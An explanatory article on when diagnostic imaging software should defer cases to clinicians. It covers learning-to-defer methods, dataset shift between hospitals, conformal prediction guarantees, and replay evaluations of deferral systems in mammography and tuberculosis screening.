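Some methods also come with a guarantee. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* uses a labelled sample, a target error rate and a confidence level to seek a rule whose true error rate on retained cases stays under the target with that confidence. Both the guarantee and the curve apply to one fixed distribution of cases. A new hospital has its own curve, and locked thresholds can correspond to any point on it.

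Like any measure computed only on retained cases, the curve leaves out deferred patients. If it weights all errors equally, a system can score better on it while missing more disease.

### Rules that learn where the clinician errs

A fixed penalty per deferral makes sense if the clinician is equally good at every case. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) dropped that assumption in *Predict Responsibly*. Their method, "learning to defer", replaces the fixed penalty with the clinician's loss on each case, and they proved that the fixed-penalty approach is the special case in which that loss never varies. In their example, a model is poor at detecting melanomas without pigment, so under Chow's rule it would pass them to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at them, the model should decide despite its uncertainty.

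Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, derived the best rule when all errors cost the same:

defer if (probability of the software's best guess) ≤ (probability that the clinician is right on such a case)

For a scan with a 12% probability of disease, the software's best guess is "healthy", which is right 88% of the time. The software should defer if clinicians are right on 93% of such scans, but keep the case if they are right on 80%. CoDoC, a deferral system from Google researchers, learns this kind of comparison from past cases.

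The rule now depends on the clinicians as well as the patients, so more can change at a new hospital. Madras and colleagues treat the decision-maker as a "fixed, unknown black-box". Mozannar and Sontag assume that all cases and the expert's decisions on them come from one distribution. *Realizable $H$-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) still defines the expert as a fixed predictor.

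An experiment by Madras and colleagues illustrates the danger, though it had a different purpose. Using health insurance records, they simulated a doctor who had extra information about each patient, then reversed 30% of the doctor's decisions about men. The system learned to defer more of the women and fewer of the men, which was right for that doctor. At a hospital where the doctors were unreliable on women, the same system would send them the wrong patients. Madras and colleagues hope that training on many decision-makers would help, because people tend to make similar mistakes. That is plausible, but their experiments used only simulated decision-makers.

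Training the software and the deferral rule together makes moving to a new hospital riskier. Software of limited capacity may do best by leaving clinicians the patients they handle well and learning to triage only the rest. In simulations by Mozannar and Sontag, software trained this way beat separately trained software by 6.4 percentage points in whole-system accuracy. At a hospital with weaker clinicians, it would have no skill of its own on the patients it had learned to leave to clinicians.

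Relearning the clinicians' weaknesses takes a lot of data. Mozannar and Sontag bound how far a learned system can fall short of the best possible one, and one term in the bound shrinks as the number of expert mistakes in the data grows, rather than the total number of cases. If clinicians are wrong on 5% of 1,000 cases, the system has only 50 mistakes to learn from.

Researchers have started to relax the assumption of a fixed expert, for example in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026). *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty* (Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) considers a treatment policy that regulators may not let a new hospital change much. Its method leaves the policy alone but still needs the new hospital's records to learn when to defer to a clinician.

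### Prevalence, appearance and meaning

*Causality matters in medical imaging* (2019) names five kinds of shift, including changes in the scanner and in how people label cases. For a deferral rule, it is enough to distinguish changes in how common the disease is, how the images look, and what a finding indicates about disease.

**Prevalence.** Suppose a patient has a calibrated risk of 2% at a hospital where 10% of patients have the disease. If the same scan comes from a hospital where 30% have it, the risk is higher, and Bayes' rule gives the new figure in terms of odds (the probability of disease divided by the probability of no disease):

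new odds = old odds × (odds at the new prevalence ÷ odds at the old prevalence)

The old odds are 0.02 ÷ 0.98 = 0.0204. The prevalence odds rise from 0.111 to 0.429, a factor of 3.86, so the new odds are 0.0787, which is a risk of 7.3%. Under a 5% limit, the software should defer this patient at the second hospital, although it cleared the same patient at the first. To stay within the limit at the second hospital, it could clear only patients whose old risk was below about 1.3%.

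With locked thresholds, the usual accuracy figures would not reveal this. In the 1,000-patient example, the software happens to defer 28% of both diseased and healthy patients, so it still defers 280 patients at 30% prevalence. Whole-system sensitivity also stays at 95.2% if the clinicians are as good as before. But the cleared group now contains about 6 diseased patients among 471, or 1.3%, compared with 0.3% at the original hospital. Together, the software and clinicians miss an average of 14.4 cases of disease per 1,000 patients, up from 4.8.

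*Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) therefore recommends recalibration after a change in prevalence, and warns that a decision rule tuned before the change may not work well after it. The correction formula is easy to apply, but it assumes that the disease looks the same at both hospitals. If the second hospital has more disease because it is a referral centre for advanced tumours, the correction will be inaccurate.

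Covariate shift occurs when the mix of images changes but the probability of disease for any given image stays the same. If the software knew that probability exactly, covariate shift would not harm Chow's rule. The rule works image by image, so only the number of patients in each group would change. Real software has to estimate the probability, and its estimates are likely to be worst for the kinds of image that were rare in its training data.

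Ideally the software would be uncertain about those images and defer them, but it can be certain and wrong even on familiar data. In *Incorporating Uncertainty in Learning to Defer Algorithms for Safe Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2021) trained 50 networks to predict from hospital records whether a patient had other serious illnesses. They tested the networks on other patients from the same dataset and deferred those on whom the networks disagreed. The networks were unanimous on 86% of patients, so the method could defer at most 14%. Its F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of positive predictions that are correct, rose only from 0.70 to 0.73.

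Covariate shift is also a strong assumption, because it requires the same image to carry the same risk at both hospitals. A new scanner can break it. Suppose the new scanner makes every nodule look fainter. A faint grey patch that meant a harmless spot on the old scanner may now be a dense nodule. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) lists scanner differences among the common causes of covariate shift, but *Causality matters in medical imaging* separates the patient's anatomy from the image, which seems a safer approach to scanners.

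The same-looking finding can also mean different things in different places. A 9 mm nodule is less likely to be cancer in a region where fungal infections often scar the lungs. If the nodules look alike, no uncertainty score computed from the image can detect this difference. *Causality matters in medical imaging* concludes that when a disease shows itself differently in the body, developers cannot correct for it without strong assumptions about what has changed. Changes in labelling have a similar effect. For example, the 29 errors in the Stockholm lung study would not have counted as errors under newer European criteria.

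In practice, several shifts occur together. *Robust and Efficient Medical Imaging with Self-Supervision* (2022) compared skin images from clinics in the United States with images from Australia and New Zealand, and found differences in cameras, population, prevalence and season. A correction for one shift can fail for another. For example, a hospital could rescale its scores until their distribution matches the one at the original hospital. This could correct for a scanner that produces faint images, but if the scores are higher because more patients are ill, it would hide the extra disease.

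*Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) makes this point about methods that correct for scanner differences, and proposes a way to tell whether prevalence, the images, or both have changed. Its categories do not include a change in what the findings mean, which would normally take confirmed diagnoses to detect.

### Hospitals A and B

In this invented example, the system keeps its locked thresholds and moves to two new hospitals. Each has 1,000 patients and a prevalence of 10%, as before. Clinicians at both still correctly judge 90% of the deferred patients who have the disease and 90% of those who don't.

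| | Original hospital | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared: diseased, healthy | 2, 598 | 2, 348 | 12, 698 |
| Deferred: diseased, healthy | 28, 252 | 58, 502 | 28, 182 |
| Flagged: diseased, healthy | 70, 50 | 40, 50 | 60, 20 |
| All deferrals | 280 | 560 | 210 |
| Software's error rate on retained cases | 7.2% | 11.8% | 4.1% |
| Whole-system sensitivity | 95.2% | 92.2% | 85.2% |
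| Whole-system specificity | 91.6% | 88.9% | 95.8% |

At Hospital A, the images are unfamiliar and many scores have moved towards the middle, so deferrals double. If deferral has to fail, it should fail this way, because the software clears no more diseased patients than before and the clinicians catch most of those it no longer flags. However, the hospital had not planned for the added workload. If the extra reading made the clinicians less careful and they found only 78% of the disease among the deferred cases, sensitivity would be as low as at Hospital B.

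At Hospital B, the scores are lower overall, as they might be with the faint scanner. The software now defers some patients it would have flagged and clears others it would have deferred. It clears 12 diseased patients, and no clinician sees them, so even perfect clinicians could not bring sensitivity above 88%.

Almost every figure a manager is likely to check looks better at Hospital B. Deferrals are down by a quarter. A risk-coverage plot shows higher coverage and a lower error rate than at the original hospital. Software and clinicians together give the right verdict on 947 patients, up from 920. All of this improvement comes from healthy patients, who make up 90% of the total, and it hides a threefold rise in missed disease.

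A jump in deferrals is therefore a useful warning, but a steady or falling deferral rate does not prove that the system is safe. The deferral rate held steady in the prevalence example and fell at Hospital B, and in both cases the system missed about three times as many diseased patients as at the original hospital.

### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered in the 1990s, puts a margin of error around a prediction and guarantees how often that margin will include the true value. It suits the measurement stage well. Suppose a hospital runs the software on 99 nodules of known volume, and the 90th smallest error is 25 mm³. For the next nodule, the software reports its reading plus or minus 25 mm³. This interval has at least a 90% chance of containing the true volume.

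The proof assumes that the new nodule is exchangeable with the other 99, which means that every ordering of the 100 nodules is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, and in 90 of them it is no larger than 25 mm³. The proof holds however good or bad the software is, but bad software produces wide intervals.

The earlier rule for deferring nodules near the 100 mm³ threshold assumed an error of up to 20%, and this interval can replace that assumption. The nodule that measured 92 mm³ would get an interval from 67 to 117 mm³, which includes the threshold, so a clinician would see the case. For a detector, the method produces a set of possible verdicts, and the system defers to a clinician if the set contains both "healthy" and "diseased".

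At a new hospital, the cases are usually no longer exchangeable. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, measured the damage on 1,503 records of noise from aircraft wings, with a target of 90%. Without a shift, the intervals contained the true value 90.2% of the time. When the team resampled the test data so that some conditions became more common, the figure fell to 82.2%. (They call this figure "coverage", which is not the same as the share of retained cases.)

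They correct for this by weighting each old case by how common cases like it are at the new site, divided by how common they were at the old one. With the true weights, the figure rose back to 90.8%. The weights do not require any diagnoses from the new site. When the team instead estimated them by training a classifier to tell old cases from new ones, the figure was 91.0%.

Weighting uses up data. Tibshirani and colleagues give a rule of thumb for the effective sample size, the number of unweighted cases that would be equally informative:

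effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² ÷ (sum of the squared weights)

Suppose 200 of 1,000 old scans have thick slices and every scan at the new hospital does. Each thick scan gets a weight of 5 and each thin one a weight of 0, so the effective sample size is 1,000² ÷ 5,000 = 200. If the old hospital had no thick scans, its data could not be reweighted to match the new hospital's.

The wing data had five variables, while a CT scan has millions of pixels, and Tibshirani and colleagues warn that the weights are difficult to estimate with many variables. They suggest using a simple summary, such as the share of patients of each sex, if patients of the same sex are alike at the two hospitals. That may be realistic when the hospitals differ in their patients' sex or age, but it would not cover an unfamiliar scanner.

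More fundamentally, this weighting corrects only for covariate shift. As *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) explains, the method assumes that the relation between inputs and outcomes stays the same. A change in prevalence breaks that assumption, since it raised the risk for the same scan from 2% to 7.3%. The faint scanner breaks it too. *Conformal Prediction Under Generalized Covariate Shift with Posterior Drift* (2025) extends weighting to cases where this relation also drifts. *JAWS* (2022) mentions an extension by Barber and colleagues that uses weights fixed in advance to handle unknown departures from exchangeability. Both extensions still require knowing or assuming something about the new hospital.

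### An average over whom?

Even when the cases are exchangeable, the guarantee holds only on average. If a developer pools cases from ten hospitals of equal size, the intervals can be right 95% of the time at nine of them and 45% at the tenth, and still average 90%. Tibshirani and colleagues cite proofs that no method can do much better in general, because a method that guaranteed 90% for practically every kind of patient, whatever the data, would have to give infinitely long intervals on average.

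For triage, the average can mislead in two further ways. First, suppose 100 of 1,000 patients are diseased, and the set of verdicts is guaranteed to contain the truth for 95% of patients. That allows 50 errors, and all 50 could be diseased patients whom the software clears. Calibrating on diseased patients separately avoids this and still works when prevalence changes, if the disease looks the same, but it requires enough diseased patients. Second, deferred cases never count as errors, because their set contains both verdicts. If the software defers 400 of the 1,000 patients, the 50 errors fall among the other 600, an error rate of 8.3% on retained cases.

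Deferral can also widen gaps between groups of patients. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* on five datasets, including one of 156,848 chest X-rays, where the task was to detect fluid around the lung. Doctors often treat such fluid with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube and miss the fluid in patients without one. Those patients matter most because they may not have been diagnosed or treated yet.

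On all five datasets, average accuracy on retained cases rose as the model deferred more. In the group with the lowest accuracy, it rose much less or fell. On the X-rays, that group's accuracy rose a little and then fell. On a language task, deferring half the cases raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next worst, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20. When the task was recognising hair colour in photographs, accuracy in the worst group fell steadily.

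Deferring low-confidence cases can lower accuracy on the cases that remain, because in a badly served group the model's confident verdicts may be mostly wrong. Suppose the model is right on 40 of 100 patients in a group, and is confident in 10 of its 40 correct verdicts and 30 of its 60 wrong ones. If it defers every patient it is unsure about, it keeps 40 and is right on 10 of them, so its accuracy in the group drops from 40% to 25%. Jones and colleagues prove more generally that, if the distribution of confidence is symmetric and meets a further condition on its shape, more deferral raises accuracy in a group where it starts above 50% and lowers it in one where it starts below.

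That work did not compare hospitals, but it suggests how a model could fail at a new one. A model that relies on tubes to detect fluid could do well in an intensive care unit, where many patients have tubes, and badly in an emergency department, where more patients have fluid that nobody has found yet. Its confidence would not reveal the difference.

Madras and colleagues report a more hopeful result, that the most accurate systems in their experiments were also the most accurate for the worst-off group. But they measured the whole system, including the simulated decision-maker's verdicts, and their software had learned where that decision-maker was reliable. Jones and colleagues looked only at the cases the model kept. Both results can be true of the same system if clinicians make up for the software's errors on the patients it serves badly. They can do that only for patients the software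 defers, which excludes those it gets wrong with confidence.

Jones and colleagues found much smaller gaps when they trained the model to do as well as possible on its worst group. More deferral then improved accuracy in every group, although on the X-rays the worst group still gained slightly less than it would have if deferrals had been spread evenly. This training requires group labels for the training cases. A developer can supply them for chest tubes, a known problem, but not for a difference that first appears at the next hospital.

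## Replays of past cases: a fixed rule and a locally tuned rule

A screening programme's archive holds old images, radiologists' verdicts on them and the diagnoses that followed. Researchers can replay these cases to estimate how accurate a system with deferral would have been, without risk to any patient. In one large replay, Leibig and colleagues tested whether fixed thresholds carry over to new sites. They set the thresholds with data from six German sites and left them unchanged at two others. In another large replay, the researchers who built CoDoC tested a locally tuned rule, using local cases to tune it in every setting.

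### How a replay works

In a replay, the software scores each archived image and applies its thresholds. The system's verdict is the software's own if it clears or flags the case, and the clinician's original verdict if it defers. For example, if a mammogram from 2014 scores 0.41, between the two thresholds, and the radiologist called it suspicious at the time, the system's verdict is "suspicious". Comparing all these verdicts with the diagnoses gives the sensitivity and specificity of the whole system.

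Since every case has both a score and a clinician's verdict, researchers can test many pairs of thresholds without anyone rereading the images. They can also compare the system with the clinician on the same patients, so neither gets easier cases.

The main assumption is that clinicians would have given the same verdicts if they had read only the deferred cases. Leibig and colleagues say cancer was about as common among the referred exams as among all exams, so their radiologists would have faced harder exams but about the usual share of cancers.

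A replay also has to assume how radiologists respond to the software's results. Leibig and colleagues propose giving the radiologist a prefilled normal report for each exam the software clears. The radiologist reads the other exams without seeing the software's result, and a warning appears if they call an exam normal that scored above the upper threshold. The replay assumes that radiologists accept every prefilled report and every warning, right or wrong. Their results would be better than the replay's if they corrected some of the software's mistakes, and worse if they dismissed correct warnings.

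### Locked thresholds at two new German sites

The German data covered 1,193,197 exams of 453,104 women between 2007 and 2020. At the six development sites, Leibig and colleagues trained the software on 70% of the women and used another 15% to set the thresholds. They set the lower threshold at the score that 97% of the cancers in this tuning data exceeded, and the upper threshold at the score that 98% of the normal exams stayed below. This pair gave the best sensitivity they could get on the tuning data without losing specificity.

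The external test used 2,793 cancers and 80,058 normal exams from the two other sites.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% |
| Software alone | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| Software with referral to the radiologist | 89.8% | 94.3% |

In the team's unrounded figures, referral raised sensitivity by 2.6 percentage points and specificity by 1.0 point compared with the radiologist alone, and the software correctly cleared 63.0% of exams. Among 10,000 women, 60 of them with cancer, that would mean one or two more cancers found, about 100 fewer false alarms, and about 3,700 exams for the radiologist to read instead of 10,000.

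Software that is less accurate than the radiologist overall can still help, because with referral its verdict is used only at the two ends of the scale, where it was more accurate than the radiologists.

The locked thresholds carried over well. Whole-system sensitivity was 89.7% in the internal test and 89.8% at the new sites, specificity was 93.8% and 94.3%, and the share of exams correctly cleared was 60.7% and 63.0%. The gain in sensitivity over a single radiologist shrank from 4.0 points to 2.6 because the radiologists at the new sites had higher sensitivity (87.2% against 85.7%), though a difference of that size could be chance.

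The team tried 16 pairs of thresholds in all. These are the external results for four of them, with the upper threshold unchanged:

| Tuning cancers above the lower threshold | Exams correctly cleared | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 73.8% | 88.3% | 95.2% |
| 97% (main result) | 63.0% | 89.8% | 94.3% |
| 98% | 53.1% | 90.7% | 93.7% |
| 99% | 44.5% | 91.0% | 93.3% |

Clearing almost three quarters of the exams instead of under half lowers sensitivity by 2.7 points. A programme short of radiologists might accept that loss, but one that mainly wants to find more cancers would not. All four pairs match or beat the single radiologist, apart from a trivial loss of specificity in the last row, so the results do not depend on one favourable pair.

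### What the German records leave out

Because the data included only cancers that screening had found, double reading by two radiologists has a sensitivity of 100% in this study by definition. The 2.6-point gain consists of cancers that one radiologist missed and the other caught, and those women were diagnosed anyway. The replay doesn't show whether the programme as a whole would have found more cancers, because it didn't count cancers that both radiologists had missed, whether the software flagged or cleared them.

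The normal exams were also a selected group. Each needed a normal follow-up at least two years later, and the team left out women who had none within 4.5 years. This excluded women who dropped out of screening or had their last exam at 69.

The data collectors had also deliberately included extra suspicious exams, so cancers made up 3.4% of the external test set, several times their share in real screening. Leibig and colleagues corrected for this with weights. For example, if exams that went to a consensus conference are 20% of the sample but 5% of the programme, each counts as a quarter of an exam. This is a standard correction, but the weights reflect the German programme as a whole. The 63.0% is therefore an estimate for a site with the national mix of exams, and a site with more difficult exams would probably clear a smaller share.

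The main limit on applying these results to a new hospital is that the eight sites were so similar. All belonged to one national programme for women aged 50 to 70 and followed the same reading rules. The tests used images from only three manufacturers (Siemens, Hologic and Fuji), all of which were in the software's training data. The team also trained the software on images from other manufacturers but left those out of the tests. The two new sites therefore added new women and radiologists, but no unfamiliar make of machine. The results are good evidence for moving the system to another German screening site, but much weaker evidence for moving it to another country.

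Vara funded the study and helped collect and analyse the data, and four of the six authors list it as an affiliation. But the team published the code and data for the evaluation, so outsiders can recompute the results. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* covers the approach's later use in routine screening at German sites.

### How CoDoC decides where to defer

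CoDoC adds a deferral rule to third-party diagnostic software. In *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*, Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022) kept the software unchanged because hospitals and regulators often can't inspect or modify a commercial product. CoDoC learns the rule from the software's score, the clinician's verdict and the correct diagnosis for each past case, and it never uses the images.

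The goal is to make this sum as large as possible for the whole system:

λ × sensitivity + (1 − λ) × specificity

The weight λ lies between 0 and 1, and a higher value puts more emphasis on finding disease. Sensitivity and specificity both add up contributions from patients at each score, so CoDoC can settle each score z separately. Four quantities matter:

- D is the share of all diseased patients who have score z.
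- H is the share of all healthy patients who have score z.
- s is the fraction of those diseased patients whom the clinician finds.
- t is the fraction of those healthy patients whom the clinician clears.

Deferring the patients at this score contributes λDs + (1 − λ)Ht to the sum. If the software flags them all, it finds every diseased patient and clears no healthy one, which contributes λD. If it clears them all, it contributes (1 − λ)H. Subtracting the software's contribution from the clinician's gives the advantage of deferring:

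where the software would flag: advantage = (1 − λ)Ht − λD(1 − s)

where the software would clear: advantage = λDs − (1 − λ)H(1 − t)

CoDoC defers wherever the advantage is positive. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2025), which adapts CoDoC to liver disease, gives the same formulas as conditional probabilities. In the first formula, deferral avoids false alarms for healthy patients whom the clinician clears, but loses the diseased patients whom the clinician misses. In the second, it finds some disease that the software would have cleared, but adds the clinician's false alarms.

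Suppose a tuning set has 100 diseased and 900 healthy patients. In one narrow band of scores, the software would flag all 55 patients, of whom 10 are diseased and 45 healthy. The clinician found 8 of the 10 and cleared 36 of the 45. Deferring the band to the clinician therefore raises specificity by 36 ÷ 900, or 4 percentage points, and lowers sensitivity by 2 ÷ 100, or 2 points. With λ at 0.5, the advantage of deferring is 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 2 = 1 point, so CoDoC defers. With λ at 0.8, it is 0.2 × 4 − 0.8 × 2 = −0.8 points, so the software flags everyone in the band.

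A narrow band may contain no diseased patients, so the tuning data leave the thresholds poorly determined. Suppose the clinician was right and the software wrong on two cases, which scored 0.42 and 0.55, and the software was right and the clinician wrong on two others, which scored 0.20 and 0.80. Any lower threshold between 0.20 and 0.42 works equally well on these four cases, but those below 0.30 would defer a future patient who scores 0.30, and those above it would clear that patient.

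CoDoC deals with this by smoothing, which replaces each past case with a small hump spread over neighbouring scores and adds the humps up. This produces four curves, one for each combination of truth and clinician's verdict, and the advantage calculated from them crosses zero at definite scores. Too little smoothing preserves chance patterns in the data and too much blurs real differences, so the team chose the amount by testing it on separate cases.

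Dvijotham and colleagues compared smoothing with a direct search for the best thresholds, an approach they attribute to Leibig and colleagues. The two methods gave almost the same results with large tuning sets, but smoothing did better on new exams when the tuning set was small.

### Why prevalence alone leaves the rule unchanged

Suppose the system in the example moves to a hospital where 300 of 1,000 patients have the disease instead of 100, but the disease, the images and the clinicians are the same. The band now has 30 diseased patients and 35 healthy ones. The clinician misses 6 of the 30 and clears 28 of the 35. Deferring still lowers sensitivity by 2 points (6 ÷ 300) and raises specificity by 4 points (28 ÷ 700), so the rule does not change for a given λ.

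This lets a hospital include extra diseased cases in its tuning set without distorting the rule, but it does not guarantee that the rule remains the best one for patients. At the original hospital, deferring the band avoids 36 false alarms and misses 2 diseased patients. At the second, it avoids 28 false alarms and misses 6 diseased patients. If a missed disease does 8 times as much harm as a false alarm, as in the earlier example of Chow's rule, deferring is worth it at the original hospital, where the misses do as much harm as 16 false alarms, but harmful at the second, where they do as much harm as 48.

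The hospital would therefore have to change λ. To minimize harm, leaving aside the cost of the clinician's time, it should choose λ so that:

λ ÷ (1 − λ) = odds of disease × (harm of a missed disease ÷ harm of a false alarm)

With a harm ratio of 8, λ should be about 0.47 at 10% prevalence and 0.77 at 30%. So CoDoC's rule is independent of prevalence only because its goal is, and someone has to account for prevalence when choosing λ.

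Other changes do affect the rule directly. The faint scanner would change D and H, and less careful clinicians would lower s or t.

### Results in British and American breast screening

In the British programme, two readers assess each exam and an arbitration panel reviews some of them (Xi and Golden, 2026, *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning*). Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC on 25,856 British women, 414 of whom had a biopsy-confirmed cancer within 39 months. In some tests CoDoC deferred to the first reader and in others to the whole double-reading process, with settings that favoured either sensitivity or specificity.

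| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| First reader | 62.7% | 92.8% |
| Double reading with arbitration | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| Software alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| CoDoC with first reader, favouring sensitivity | 72.6% | 91.8% |
| CoDoC with first reader, favouring specificity | 64.4% | 96.5% |
| CoDoC with double reading, favouring sensitivity | 71.0% | 95.1% |
| CoDoC with double reading, favouring specificity | 68.3% | 96.9% |

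These readers may have been as good as the German ones, even though a single German radiologist scored 87.2%. The British reference standard is harder to score well on because it counts cancers that surfaced up to 39 months after the exam, many of which nobody could have been expected to see on it. Counting them also makes the standard fairer for judging what a screening programme misses.

The method in the last row has the most impressive results. Compared with double reading, it has slightly higher sensitivity and higher specificity, and it needs 0.7 readings per exam instead of 2.1. Dvijotham and colleagues report a 25% reduction in false positives, though the specificities in their preprint imply a reduction of about a fifth (from 3.9% of healthy women to 3.1%).

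The settings that favour sensitivity deserve more caution. With double reading, CoDoC found more cancers, but specificity fell by one percentage point, so about a quarter more healthy women had a false alarm. The team classed specificity as no worse than with double reading because their margin allowed a drop of up to 5 points. In screening, where almost all women are healthy, a 5-point drop would more than double the false alarms.

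They also compared CoDoC with individual British readers whose verdicts had not been used to tune the rule. CoDoC improved on each of them in sensitivity, specificity or both, with average gains of 5.4 points in sensitivity and 0.9 points in specificity. This is evidence that the rule does not depend on a few particular readers, although all of them worked in the same national programme.

The British test set also came from a source used to develop the software. Google Health (2020) describes the set as a random 10% of the women screened at St. George's Hospital and the Jarvis Breast Screening Centre. The tuning cases came from the same national image database, and the software had trained on other data from it.

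The team also tested CoDoC with software from different developers, on 7,074 exams from NYU Langone Health in New York. CoDoC matched the radiologists' sensitivity of 96.7%, raised specificity from 84.5% to 90.9%, and reduced the number of exams radiologists read by 53%. The software alone did much worse, with a sensitivity of 86.7% and a specificity of 70.0%. The test set had only about 30 cancers, so a sensitivity of 96.7% means 29 were detected, and one cancer more or fewer would change the figure by more than 3 points. The reference standard included only cancers confirmed by biopsy within 120 days, which favours the radiologists because a cancer they missed would seldom be biopsied that soon.

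A third test used the same software as in Britain on 8,981 American exams with 174 cancers. Sensitivity and specificity were 50.0% and 88.0% for the radiologists, and 48.3% and 86.3% for the software. CoDoC reached 56.9% and 87.5% when tuned for sensitivity, or 50.0% and 91.2% when tuned for specificity, with 55% fewer readings. The gain in sensitivity was 6.9 points (confidence interval 0.4 to 13.2), or 12 cancers. Unlike the software, the radiologists could also look at tomosynthesis, a form of mammography that shows the breast in thin layers.

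Dvijotham and colleagues present this as a population that the software had never seen, but the preprint is inconsistent, so it is unclear whether that is true. The passage on adapting to a new population calls the data "US Mammography Dataset 2", which elsewhere in the preprint means the NYU exams. But all the gains reported in that passage match the table's results for "US Mammography Dataset 1", which the preprint describes as one of the software's two training sets. The percentages in that table also fit 174 cancers exactly. AuntMinnie's *AI performs well in large-scale breast screening study* (2020) names Northwestern as the source of the American data for an earlier version of the software. The preprint lists data from Northwestern, NYU and St. Clair Hospital, so a third American source may explain the inconsistency.

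### Five tuberculosis products in Dhaka

The tuberculosis data came from 23,954 people at three screening centres in Dhaka, Bangladesh, and none of the five commercial products had been trained on data from there. The task was to decide from a chest X-ray who needed an Xpert test, a genetic test of sputum that also served as the reference standard. Dvijotham and colleagues tuned CoDoC on half of the people and tested it on the other half. The radiologists had a sensitivity of 89.4% and a specificity of 62.4%.

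| Product | Software alone: sensitivity, specificity | With CoDoC: sensitivity, specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.9%, 65.6% | 90.5%, 68.3% |
| 2 | 89.5%, 62.5% | 89.3%, 64.2% |
| 3 | 89.7%, 62.7% | 89.2%, 67.7% |
| 4 | 91.9%, 67.9% | 90.6%, 70.8% |
| 5 | 92.8%, 69.1% | 91.8%, 71.7% |

Deferral improved products 1 to 3, although each was already at least as accurate as the radiologists on both measures. A less accurate reader can still help if they do better than the product on patients in some range of scores.

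These improvements required radiologists to read one X-ray in every 2.9 for product 1, one in 3.7 for product 2 and one in 3.8 for product 3. If CoDoC deferred healthy people as often as everyone else, radiologists would have read about 13 X-rays for each unnecessary Xpert test avoided with product 1, 16 with product 2 and 5 with product 3. A clinic with few radiologists might reasonably prefer to do the extra tests.

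For products 4 and 5, specificity rose but sensitivity fell by at least a percentage point, and Dvijotham and colleagues found no real improvement over the software alone. Raising either product's threshold would give a similar trade-off without involving a radiologist.

To test whether a more complex rule could have done better, they let CoDoC use up to ten separate deferral ranges and tuned it directly on the test cases. This would invalidate an ordinary test, but here it gives an upper limit on how well such a rule could do. Products 4 and 5 still barely improved. At almost every score, the software did about as well as the radiologists or better, so no rule based on the score alone could help much. A rule that used other information, such as the patient's symptoms, might still find cases where the radiologist does better.

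This analysis may be CoDoC's most useful contribution for a hospital. A hospital with enough past cases can use it to find out whether deferral is worth having before changing anyone's work. In Dhaka, the two best of the five products would have failed that check.

### How many local cases does tuning take?

In all four settings, CoDoC learned its rule from local cases.

| Setting | Cases for tuning | Test cases | Software trained on local data? |
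|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 60,755 (1,198 cancers) | 25,856 (414 cancers) | Yes |
| NYU | 7,074 (26 cancers) | 7,074 (about 30 cancers) | Yes |
| Other American test | 8,783 (139 cancers) | 8,981 (174 cancers) | Unclear |
| Dhaka | about 12,000 | about 12,000 | No |

The team used part of each tuning set only to choose between versions of the rule. In Britain, they set the rule itself using 12,169 cases with 243 cancers. The results show that local tuning can work, even with software that is new to the patients, as in Dhaka, but not that a rule tuned in London would work in New York. To test that, the team could have applied the British rule unchanged to the American exams and compared it with the locally tuned one.

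If tuning needs only a few cases, any hospital could do it, and the distinction between a fixed rule and a locally tuned one hardly matters. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2023) report in *Enhancing diagnostic accuracy of medical AI systems via selective deferral to clinicians* that CoDoC beat both the software and the clinician in a new population after training on only 40 local cases. Dvijotham and Cemgil (2023), in *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*, give the typical number as "a few hundred examples".

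The number of cancers matters more than the number of cases. In the American tuning set with 139 cancers, 1.6% of exams had cancer, so 40 exams chosen at random would contain fewer than one cancer on average, too few to learn where clinicians miss them. The 40 cases presumably included cancers chosen deliberately, which is acceptable because extra cancers do not distort the rule. But a hospital that screens healthy women would have to review well over a thousand exams to collect 20 cancers.

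Even 20 cancers are too few to estimate the clinicians' sensitivity precisely. If they found 10 of the 20, their true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 73%, and CoDoC also has to estimate how it varies with the score. Smoothing helps by using data from neighbouring scores, but it can't supply information that the sample lacks. The 40-case claim is encouraging if other draws of 40 cases give similar rules, but a single good draw would be weak evidence.

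Dvijotham and Cemgil, two of CoDoC's developers, call the research "purely theoretical" and point out that none of it took place in a working clinic. Google funded the research and employs most of the team.

### Later replays in the Netherlands and China

A Dutch replay comes closest to repeating the German study. AuntMinnie's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening* describes how Verboom and colleagues (2025) used ScreenPoint Medical's software on 41,469 exams of 15,522 women. The software decided whether to recall a woman only when its confidence was high, and two radiologists read the remaining exams. Unlike the German data, the Dutch data included cancers that surfaced between screening rounds, but only 34, compared with 332 found by screening.

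The team measured confidence using the entropy of the prediction for the most suspicious region of the mammogram. Entropy is highest, and confidence lowest, when the predicted probability is near 50%. The Radiological Society of North America's *AI improves mammogram interpretation* reports that the system found 6.6 cancers per 1,000 exams and recalled 23.7 women per 1,000, both similar to double reading.

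In *AI guided hybrid reading maintains mammography accuracy*, radiologists still had to read 61.9% of the exams. The saving is far smaller than in Germany, but the comparison here is with two radiologists instead of one.

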